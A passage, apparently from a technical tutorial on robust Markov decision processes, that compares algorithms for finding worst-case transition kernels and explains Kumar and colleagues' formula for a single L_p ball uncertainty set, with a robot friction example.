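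One algorithm in the paper avoids this by adding random noise to each move, which lets the search escape local minima. It finds the true worst case but can take a very long time, as expected for an NP-hard problem. A faster algorithm gives an approximate answer, with an error that grows the further the set is from rectangular. For rectangular sets, it reaches any chosen accuracy, and its bound on the number of steps is smaller than the earlier one by a factor of $|S|^3|A|$, which is ten million for 100 states and 10 actions.

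A third algorithm alternates between finding the worst kernel and improving the policy. The number of rounds it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best stationary policy is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, and each round still requires finding a worst kernel. The method also does not consider history-dependent policies, which can do better when the set links different states.

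Kumar and colleagues consider a single $L_p$ ball around the whole kernel. Write $J$ for the policy's nominal value, $v$ for its nominal state values and $d(s,a)$ for its expected discounted visits to each pair. The worst-case value is

$$J-\gamma\max_{b,k}\ \frac{\big(\sum_{s}k(s)v(s)\big)\big(\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)b(s,a)\big)}{1+\gamma\sum_s k(s)v_b(s)}.$$

Here $b$ divides the budget among the state-action pairs, and $k$ determines which next states lose probability and which gain it. The entries of $k$ sum to zero, and its norm is at most 1. The term $v_b(s)$ is the value state $s$ would have under the nominal kernel if the reward for each pair were $b(s,a)$.

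Everything in this formula comes from the nominal kernel, so the planner can search over two vectors without recomputing values for each candidate kernel. Kumar and colleagues report that algorithms based on it perform much better than brute-force search. They call these problems "potentially tractable", which is weaker than proving them tractable. Finding the best $b$ for a fixed $k$ is easy, as is finding the best $k$ for a fixed $b$, but the formula multiplies the two, so a search that alternates between them can stop at a local optimum. The formula also requires the same small radius as the closed form for rectangular $L_p$ balls.

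A single ball makes it less likely that the worst case combines many large independent errors, but it does not represent errors that share a cause. For the robot, the smallest $L_2$ ball that contains the full friction range also contains the kernel in which the ramp and the floor both go wrong by 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.64, the same as with a rectangular set.
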